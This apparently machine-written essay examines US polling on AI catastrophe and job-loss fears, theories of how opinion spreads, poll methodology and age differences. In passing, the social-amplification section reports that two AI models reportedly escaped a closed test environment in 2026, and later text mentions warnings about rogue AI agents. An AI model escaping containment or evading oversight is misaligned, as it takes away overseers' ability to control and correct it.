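# How Concern About Advanced AI Spreads: Age, Politics, Media and the Prospects for Safety Regulation

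## What would it mean for concern about AI to spread?

Artificial intelligence (AI) worries many people who have no part in building it. Pollsters have asked Americans about its benefits and risks since at least 2018, and far more often since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They repeatedly ask about two dangers, AI catastrophe and job loss. AI catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Job loss means a fall in employment because of AI, either across the economy or for the person answering. Lay opinion means the views of people who neither work on AI nor follow specialist writing about it. Their views on these two dangers may affect how much governments regulate the companies that build AI.

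### Catastrophe and job loss

Specialists who fear catastrophe argue that nobody can fully check what aims an AI system has picked up, because developers train it on large amounts of data instead of writing out its rules. They warn that a system pursuing the wrong aim might be impossible to stop if it were better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives two specialists' estimates of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom). Doubters reply that the argument depends on several uncertain steps, and that nobody can check a probability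 for an event without precedent. Some add that companies gain from talk that makes their products sound powerful.

Some people expect AI to cause job loss because firms have a financial reason to replace workers with software that can do the same tasks. AI has also taken on tasks in writing, programming and analysis at the same time, which leaves displaced workers fewer similar occupations to move into. Those who doubt that AI will cause job loss point out that most jobs combine many tasks, only some of which AI does well. They also note that earlier machines eliminated whole occupations while total employment grew, because cheaper goods left customers with money to spend on other things.

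Workers can see when a departing colleague isn't replaced, and employment statistics would eventually show a large loss of jobs. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so lay people's views of it have to come from intermediaries such as reporters, films, politicians, relatives, or creators (people who build a following with videos or posts). One would therefore expect opinion about catastrophe to depend more on who is talking, and opinion about jobs more on what people see at work. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, note that news stories put job losses, invasion of privacy and threats to human existence under a single storyline of technology out of control. Someone who comes away "worried about AI" could have any of the three in mind.

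### Four meanings of "concern"

Surveys use the word "concern" for at least four things. The weakest is awareness, which means having heard that some people expect AI to cause a disaster. Belief goes further, since the person also thinks the disaster is likely. For example, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, in the Cobb County Courier, reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in the United States said they believe AI will threaten the future of humanity. Worry is a feeling, and it need not follow from belief. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) uses "concern" for how people feel about AI's growing place in everyday life, without naming a particular danger.

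The last meaning is salience, or how an issue ranks against others. In a survey that two journalism professors ran in North Carolina in 1968, interviewers asked, "What are you most concerned about these days?" and explained that they wanted the two or three things the government should act on. A person could be very worried about AI and still leave it off that list because rent and medical bills come first.

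These four can change independently. A warning that reaches a hundred million people almost certainly raises awareness, but it may leave their estimates of the danger unchanged. Someone can accept a 10% chance of extinction without feeling much about it, just as most people feel little about their own deaths on an ordinary day. Worry about AI can also rise for years without AI moving up the ranking of people's concerns, if worry about everything else rises too. Saying that concern is spreading therefore means little without saying which kind.

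### How opinion travels

Researchers have offered seven main accounts of how opinions like these spread through a population. Most predate AI as a public issue by decades, and several predate the internet.

The 1968 survey studied agenda-setting, the effect of coverage on which issues people think important. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill who had not yet settled on a presidential candidate, and coded the political content of the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The emphasis the news gave to the main issues correlated almost perfectly, at 0.967, with the importance voters gave them. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about the party or candidate they leaned towards, which suggests that they had not simply absorbed the news about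 their own side. McCombs and Shaw noted that a correlation does not prove the effect. They compared whole groups over a handful of issues, and editors may follow their readers as well as lead them. Coverage of AI differs in emphasis in ways that could produce such an effect. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones to its social, economic and environmental costs.

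Framing is how a message presents an issue, regardless of how much coverage the issue gets. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more prominent, so as to favour a particular account of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Entman's example is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The safe option was chosen by 72% when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22% when it was described as leaving 400 to die. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, say that agenda-setting affects whether people think about an issue, while framing affects how they think about it. They also suspect that mere exposure may be enough to set an agenda, while framing is likelier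 to need an attentive audience. In their account, a frame also fails if it draws on a concept that the audience lacks and the story does not supply. In AI coverage, Brewer and colleagues found the "social progress" frame in 55% of news items from March to October 2020 and the rival "Pandora's box" frame in 33%.

Both of those effects can follow from a single week of news, but cultivation is much slower. George Gerbner and four colleagues, in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), describe a project that began in 1967 and catalogued the content of American television drama year after year. They then compared heavy viewers with light viewers of similar background, and attributed differences in how they saw the world to television. On this view, the influence comes from patterns that recur across programmes, rather than from any single one. This repetition is also supposed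 to pull viewers from different groups towards a common outlook, an effect that Gerbner, Gross and colleagues named mainstreaming in *Mainstreaming of America*. An AI example would be a lifetime of watching films about murderous machines, from HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to Skynet in the *Terminator* series. The theory assumes that nearly everyone watches much the same material, which was roughly true of American television in the 1970s but is doubtful now that people see different feeds on their phones.

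Concern can also spread through conversation. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues discovered the role of conversation more or less by accident, when they repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town during a presidential campaign. Few changed their minds, and those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. This led to the idea of a two-step flow, in which the media reach attentive "opinion leaders", who pass the ideas on to everyone else. An AI example is a nephew who watches long interviews with AI researchers and brings them up at a family dinner. Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the model in *Personal Influence*, with a study of how women in Decatur, Illinois, made decisions about food, fashion, films and politics. Many decades later, Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, listed the corrections the model had needed. Two steps are probably too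 few, leaders and followers often swap roles, influence tends to come from equals, and influential people may also lead the resistance to a new idea. Katz considered the model's status in the age of social media unclear.

Political leaders differ from other intermediaries because followers can use a leader's position as a shortcut to their own. The standard source on these elite cues is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, Zaller starts from the premises that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics and that they rarely hold fixed views on specific issues. When asked, they form an answer from whatever is on their minds. Zaller's best-known case is President Nixon's 1971 speech announcing price controls. Support for controls rose from 37% to 82% among Republican activists almost overnight,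 while the public as a whole moved about 10 points. The people who shifted most had both heard the message and trusted Nixon. Zaller's later essay, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, stands by the core model but concedes that the book gave too little weight to opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. Fear for one's own job may be one of these.

AI offers a partial test of Zaller's account because opinion on it did not initially divide along party lines. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of American state legislators, found broad early support for AI policy in both parties and attributed this partly to the absence of established partisan cues. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in an annual survey of company reputations, Republicans and Democrats rated AI companies about equally in 2024 but very differently in 2026, after an administration that promotes AI had taken office.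 This timing fits Zaller's account, but disliking a company is different from fearing a catastrophe, and the two parties' voters could have diverged for other reasons.

The remaining two accounts describe how reactions feed further reactions. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes provoke enormous responses. It compares information about a risk to a signal passing through a chain of "stations", such as scientists, agencies, news media, activist groups and friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message, drops others and attaches values to it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk. The response can then have its own effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island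 nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anybody through radiation, yet it brought stricter rules, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and may have hardened attitudes to other complex technologies. Society can also play down dangers, and Kasperson and colleagues give smoking and indoor radon as examples. A possible example for AI is the two OpenAI models that, by Lichtenberg's account, reportedly escaped a closed test environment in 2026, after which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing development. The framework's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome, whether the response is large or small. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict specific reactions.

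An availability cascade is a narrower mechanism. People judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, so a claim seems more plausible as more people repeat it, which leads still more people to repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, identify two motives for joining in. Some people know little about the matter and reasonably take others' apparent belief as evidence. Others go along to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, companies and officials who understand this process and try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They hold that such campaigns often do good, by getting the public to care about neglected problems, and sometimes do great harm. Lichtenberg used the idea to help explain the reach of one resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, and rightly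 noted that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

These accounts overlap, and more than one can be right. But they differ in their predictions about whose views will change, how fast, and in which sense of "concern".

| Account | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | AI climbs the list of important issues as coverage grows, even when the coverage is cheerful | Years of heavy coverage with no change in ranking |
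| Framing | Equal amounts of coverage in different terms lead to different judgements | The same judgements whichever terms people read |
| Cultivation | Heavy viewers drift away from light viewers of the same background over years, with no jump after any one film | No difference between heavy and light viewers of the same background |
| Two-step flow | People who never saw the coverage change their minds after talking to someone who did | Concern that follows a person's own media use and ignores that of friends and family |
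| Elite cues | A party gap opens after leaders diverge, and is widest among people who follow politics closely | Partisans who hold their view after their leaders take the opposite one |
| Social amplification | An event that hurts few people brings new rules and distrust, some of it directed at other technologies | Responses in proportion to the direct harm |
| Availability cascade | Belief jumps without new evidence, and people endorse the claim more in public than in private | Belief that moves in step with the evidence, and private answers that match public ones |

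Another, simpler explanation to rule out is that people grow more concerned because they have noticed, at work or on their own phones, that AI has become more capable. News coverage would rise at the same time for the same reason, so coverage and concern would correlate even if no readers got their views from the news.

### How to read a poll about AI

Most of the evidence on this comes from surveys, which recruit people in different ways. A probability panel starts with random sampling, often from a list of home addresses, so that every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. The Pew Research Center, where Anderson and Bishop work, runs one. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who usually join online for small rewards. YouGov's polls are the best-known example. Opt-in polls are cheaper and quicker, and many predict elections fairly well. They are riskier for questions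 about AI, because people who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other people. Careless answers can also distort results. If one respondent in twenty ticks yes or no at random, 2.5% of respondents will appear to hold a belief that nobody holds.

Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers. Suppose that people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of a sample. Each young person's answer counts double, and everyone else's counts for a little less. Weighting corrects imbalances in traits that the pollster has measured and can compare with the population, such as age, sex, education and region, but not in traits the pollster hasn't measured, such as a liking for gadgets that is stronger among volunteers of every age than among the public.

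The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling, not other sources of error such as leading questions. If pollsters could repeat a survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in every 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a percentage near 50, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of people who answered. A sample of 1,000 gives about 3.1 points, and a subgroup of 500 gives about 4.4. The formula assumes random sampling, so an opt-in poll has no margin of error in the strict sense. Pollsters who report one are also assuming that their weighting has worked.

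The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's result because it has the sampling error of both. For two subgroups of 500, each with a margin of 4.4 points, the margin on the gap is 4.4 × √2, or about 6.2 points. If 52% of younger adults and 47% of older adults call AI a threat, that five-point difference could easily be noise. Weighting widens the margin further, because a sample in which some answers count more than others holds less information than its size suggests. Statisticians call this loss a design effect. With a design effect of 1.5, a subgroup of 500 is only as precise as an unweighted one of about 333, so the margin for each group grows to 5.4 points and the margin on the gap to 7.6. The seven-point difference between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI will threaten humanity would exceed the margin with 500 people from each party and no design effect, but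 not with a design effect of 1.5.

Pollsters also compare many groups at once, and with ten independent comparisons there is about a 40% chance that at least one gap will look real by luck alone. The best remedy is to repeat the poll. If four separate polls of that size include the same question, the margin of error on their average gap falls by half, from 6.2 points to 3.1. A five-point age gap that means little in any one poll is hard to dismiss as the average of all four.

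## How many people worry, and how much depends on the question asked?

Roughly half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and roughly seven in ten expect it to reduce the number of jobs. The figures for jobs are fairly steady across pollsters. The figures for catastrophe range from about 7% to 73%, and most of that spread seems to come from differences in the questions asked.

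### General unease

Pew has the longest survey series. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest answers, from 3,488 American adults on Pew's probability panel.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
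|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT appeared. The four readings since then are within two points of each other, and the latest has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The total has stayed level partly because concern has risen among adults under 30 and fallen among people aged 50 to 64. Pew changed the question's wording before the jump, so the change does not explain it. The 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew had dropped that version by December 2022, when the result moved by only a point.

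A sudden step followed by three flat years doesn't fit well with cultivation, which should work slowly. It fits a burst of news coverage and people's first encounter with a chatbot equally well. The series could also miss a large increase in how strongly people feel, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now gives the same answer both times.

Other ways of asking give quite different totals. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. At almost the same time, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of ten feelings and asked them to tick all that applied, and 47% ticked "concerned". These results are compatible with each other and with Pew's. On Quinnipiac's scale a person can be both somewhat concerned and somewhat excited, and 35% described themselves as excited.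 Pew makes such people choose one feeling or puts them in a middle category, "equally both". If that group counted as concerned, Pew's 2026 figure would be 89%.

People are more likely to expect AI to be bad for society than for them personally. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. YouGov found a wider gap that spring, with 46% expecting AI to be bad for society and 28% for them personally.

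### The country's jobs and one's own

Pew also asks whether, over the next 20 years, AI will lead to more jobs in the United States, fewer jobs, or not much difference. The share who answered "fewer" rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, more than sampling error can explain. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The expectation of job loss has therefore kept growing while Pew's measure of general unease has not.

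Two other surveys gave lower figures, and both made it easier to give a noncommittal answer. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 64% expected fewer jobs and 18% were not sure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults on a probability panel in June and July, found that 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years and 23% expected good and bad effects to balance.

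Far fewer people fear for their own jobs than expect job losses nationally. In YouGov's spring poll, 64% of all respondents expected fewer jobs in the country. Among those in work, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were very or somewhat concerned about losing their job or having their hours or salary cut. The gap between the last two figures may be noise, because fewer than half of the sample had jobs.

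The figure for personal worry depends on whom the pollster counts and what the question covers. In February and March 2026, Annenberg found that 29% of adults were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with YouGov's 36%. But YouGov asked only people who were working, and 30% of Annenberg's respondents were not. Among Annenberg's working respondents, the share comes to about 41%. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job, while 35% of everyone who had not retired worried about its impact on their future career. In May 2026, an Economist poll by YouGov asked about jobs that people or their families depend on, which would include a spouse's job and perhaps a child's, and 51% were very or somewhat worried.

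Personal worry has probably grown too. In late 2024, 72% of respondents to a YouGov survey were not concerned about losing their job or hours to AI, according to MarketingProfs. In spring 2026, the equivalent share of workers was 55%.

People can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still feel safe in their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten of the workers who expected to keep theirs. Pew's question also covers the next 20 years, during which many of today's workers will retire. Some of the gap may still be wishful thinking, but these polls cannot show how much.

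Job loss is the more visible of the two dangers, but few people report knowing anyone who has been affected. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 74% of respondents said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and another 13% were unsure. That leaves about 13% who knew of a case, while 64% expected the country to have fewer jobs. Using AI doesn't seem to make a difference either. In Annenberg's summer survey, 57% of people who used AI many times a month or almost daily expected a negative effect on jobs, as did 58% of people who had not used it in the past month. For most people, then, the expectation of job loss comes from what they have heard or worked out rather than from experience, much like their view of catastrophe.

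### Six measures of catastrophe

The highest figure for catastrophe comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30. One of the lowest comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveyed adults in Great Britain in summer 2024. The others come from YouGov's opt-in panel in the United States and include two polls that YouGov ran in April 2023 and one it ran for Yahoo in October 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

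| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? (paraphrase) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is the prediction "AI will destroy humanity" to come true at some point? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
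| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | The same | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of these 11 things are most likely to cause human extinction? Pick up to three | 16% picked robots or AI |
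| Rethink Priorities, July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | List three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 9% named AI |

Results differ most depending on whether the pollster mentions AI and whether AI has to compete with other dangers. Rethink Priorities gave people three blank spaces to fill in, with no suggestions. Of those asked, 58% named climate change, 42% named nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% named pandemics. AI, at 9%, was about level with natural disasters and well behind asteroids and other cosmic events. When YouGov showed British people a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Climate change did worse with the list, at 38%, partly because most people chose two items from it but filled all three of Rethink Priorities' spaces. The higher figure for AI is more telling because people chose fewer items. Rethink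 Priorities suggests that the idea may not occur to people until they see it, at which point they find it plausible, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

A list also makes people choose between AI and other threats, which a rating scale does not. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 66% about a world war doing so, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI. Someone who worried about all five but could pick only three could reasonably leave AI out. The 16% and the 45% can therefore both be accurate, because the first measures how many people put AI among the top few threats to human survival and the second measures how many express concern when asked about it.

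### Concern and likelihood

Answers to a question about concern depend on both how likely an outcome seems and how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still be "very concerned", because the loss would be total. Conversely, in the 2023 poll, 62% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, presumably because some believers look forward to that event or accept it. For AI, the two figures were nearly equal, at 44% and 46%, so the difference between likelihood and concern explains little of the spread in this case.

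"Likely" is vague. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. A person who believes 15% might well tick "somewhat likely" if the next option down is "not very likely". Of the 53% in the Yahoo poll, 20% chose "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely" (the sum differs due to rounding). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with 27% of registered voters thinking extinction from AI likely.

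Agreement bias probably inflated the Yahoo result as well. People tend to go along with whatever statement a pollster presents, particularly on a subject they have not thought about. The Yahoo poll listed five predictions about AI, and a majority called each one likely. For example, 61% said it was likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% said it was likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. Since those shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. Someone could consistently do that by giving each a moderate chance, but it seems more likely that many people were agreeing with each statement as it came. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) provides weaker evidence of the same bias. Among Americans, 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross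 boundaries that should not be crossed", and 65.9% agreed that it will let humanity push beyond its current limits, but those two views are compatible.

The published results for the Yahoo question also had no "not sure" option, which can make polls harder to compare. Gottfried and colleagues' Pew survey found that 63% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, with 16% unsure. The Economist poll found 71%, with nobody unsure. Among people in the Pew survey who gave an opinion, the share was 75%, so the Economist poll no longer shows more concern.

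The same adjustment explains part of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45%. In YouGov's poll 18% were not sure, while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people with an opinion, the figures are 74% and 54%, which still leaves a gap of 20 points. Some of this must come from the wording, since saying that a system "could potentially threaten" survival is a much weaker claim than saying it will cause the end of the human race. The rest may be a real change in opinion, because Quinnipiac polled after warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news.

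### Preambles and the conjunction effect

Two YouGov polls both put concern about AI at 46%, though the second was redesigned after criticism of the first. People who distrust polls on this subject often suspect leading questions, and YouGov's first poll of April 2023 was open to that objection. Before asking about extinction, it asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then described an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". The second poll, of 1,000 people, asked about the end of humanity in general first, listed eight other possible causes alongside AI, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible (10% did), and moved the letter to later in the survey.

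The second poll also included an experiment in which YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% with no preamble, 61% with a preamble about the letter, and 60% when the preamble also gave the critics' reply. With about 330 people per version, the margin of error on a difference is seven or eight points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but not a very large one. The first poll had found 69% support using the same preamble about the letter, so the wording of the question does not explain the eight-point difference between the polls.

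The conditions in a question may affect answers more than its preamble does. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the advocacy group that organised the open letter, reported that half of Americans consider "significant harm to humanity" very likely if companies build advanced AI "without proper safeguards". An optimist who expects proper safeguards could agree, and "significant harm" includes outcomes far short of catastrophe. The result describes what people expect from careless development, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a forecast.

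YouGov found a subtler distortion in its second 2023 poll. Early on, before mentioning any cause, it asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war fears extinction. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific scenario more probable than the broader category that contains it. A named cause gives them something to picture. The 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is too large to be chance, though the three-point gap for AI could easily be. In March 2026 YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a few weeks later its spring poll found 45% concerned about AI doing so. That difference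 is also small but in the same direction. Naming AI probably raises the result somewhat, and the effect would apply to every question in the table except Rethink Priorities' blank spaces.

### Has fear of catastrophe grown?

Because wording matters so much, only repeats of the same question can show a trend. The best available is YouGov's question about the end of the human race. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter, 46% were concerned. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, and by spring 2026 it was back to 45%. Both changes exceed the margin of error for comparing two polls of that size, which is about five points. Fear of extinction therefore seems to have faded after the first wave of publicity and then recovered, with no net growth over three years in which AI became far more capable. The spring poll came before the warnings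 of September 2026, so YouGov would have to ask the question again to show whether those warnings affected concern.

The makeup of YouGov's panel could also affect the measured level of concern. In 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Part of this gap reflects age, because younger people use AI more and worried more about extinction. But if YouGov's volunteers use AI more than other people their age, its figures for concern about extinction will be somewhat too high.

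Fear of extinction is also less intense than fear about jobs. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 45% of Americans were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs, and 18% were very concerned about it ending the human race. Fake video and audio worried them most, with 63% very concerned. Headlines usually combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned, which hides much of this difference.

### Misuse or runaway machines

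People who worry that AI threatens human survival may not have the same threat in mind as specialists. Quinnipiac also asked in September 2026 which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% chose humans using AI, 33% chose autonomous agents, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion.

A terrorist with an AI-designed virus could cause a catastrophe, so the 52% are not dismissing the danger. But the result means that the 73% concerned about human survival do not all endorse the argument that developers may lose control of a system with the wrong aims. Many may be picturing a hostile government or a criminal. The question forced a choice, so it cannot show how many people fear both. YouGov's spring poll suggests that many do, since 57% were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions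 and 44% about the creation of harmful weapons. And 33% is arguably a large share for a danger that few people could have described five years ago.

### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, which included India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

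Some of the gap may come from how Pew reached people. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on responses from 28,333 people outside the United States, collected between January and April 2025. Interviewers telephoned people in Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of the European countries, and visited them in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and several others. Most Americans on Pew's panel answer online. People tend to give more positive answers to an interviewer than online, so comparisons between countries Pew surveyed in the same way are safer than comparisons with the United States.

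In the Western countries with comparable data, similar shares of people name AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Rethink Priorities cites a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which asked smaller samples a similar open question. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI, compared with the British 9%. When YouGov had people choose from a list, about 17% of British people picked AI in 2023 and 16% of Americans did in 2025. In both countries, AI came behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids, in that order. Americans are more uneasy about AI in daily life, but they are no more likely than the British to put it among the top threats to human survival.

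Evidence from Asia mostly concerns attitudes to AI in general. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, concludes that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They may not be less afraid of catastrophe, though, because American surveys suggest that enthusiasm for AI can coexist with fear that it might end in disaster. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet frequent users were the group most worried about extinction in YouGov's 2023 poll. GovAI's review notes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it and can also be more concerned about particular risks.

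## How do the young and the old differ?

How the young and the old differ depends on the danger. In the latest American polls, adults under 30 are about as uneasy about AI in daily life as people over 65. They are probably more likely to expect it to cut jobs, but no more likely to fear that it will end the human race. In 2023, older people were far more uneasy and younger people were far more afraid of extinction, but both gaps have closed within three years.

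### AI in daily life

The longest record by age comes from Pew's question on whether AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. McClain and Park report the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
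| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023. After that it stayed roughly level among people over 65 and rose slightly among those aged 30 to 49. Among adults under 30 it slipped to 39% in 2024, then rose 16 points in two years, reaching a majority for the first time. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups shrank from 20 points to 4, which is small enough to be sampling error. Young adults are still a little more enthusiastic, with 11% more excited than concerned, compared with 4% of people aged 65 and over. The share among young adults was 25% in 2021.

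It is unclear why concern fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. They still expect harm, since 72% of them think AI will lead to fewer jobs. The survey method doesn't seem to explain the fall, although people tend to sound more positive when they speak to an interviewer. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that its panel surveys were entirely online until June 2024, but a switch to the phone should have affected people over 65 at least as much, and their concern has hardly changed.

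A yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University found a similar late rise in concern among young adults. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The figure for all adults was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, so young adults went from ten points below the average to eight points above it. The share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose from 29% to 41% in a single year.

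Young adults are now the age group most pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026) reports that they were more likely than older people to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 47% of under-30s expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) notes that some of the age gap arises because older people are less sure what to expect.

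Broad questions about concern hide these differences between age groups, because so many people say yes that the groups have little room to differ. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 78% of Generation Z (here, adults born from 1997 to 2008) and 82% of baby boomers were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

### Age, cohort and period effects

Three kinds of effect could explain why young adults became more concerned. An age effect changes people in the same direction when they reach a certain stage of life. A cohort effect is shared by people born in the same years and stays with them as they grow older. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone alive at the time, such as the release of ChatGPT.

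Statisticians cannot fully separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, because a person's age always equals the survey year minus the birth year. Suppose concern follows the formula *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year. Adding any number *k* to both *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* leaves every prediction the same, because *k* × (age + birth year − survey year) is zero. The same data therefore fit many different mixtures of the three effects, and researchers can choose between them only by using evidence or assumptions from outside the data to judge how large each effect could plausibly be.

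Growing older explains very little of the rise in Pew's figures. In 2021, people aged 30 to 49 were only three points more concerned than people under 30, although they were about 16 years older on average. At that rate, aging five years would add about one point.

New arrivals to the under-30 group explain more of the rise in concern, but not all of it. In 2026 the group combined people aged 23 to 29, who had also belonged to it in 2021, with people aged 18 to 22, who had been too young for the 2021 survey. If there were equal numbers at each age and the older set had stayed at 31%, then 89% of the younger set would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the total to 55%. No survey has found anything close to that. Between 2024 and 2026, only 18- and 19-year-olds were new to the group. Even if all of them had been concerned and everyone else had stayed at 39%, the total would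 have reached only 49%, so many young people must have changed their minds.

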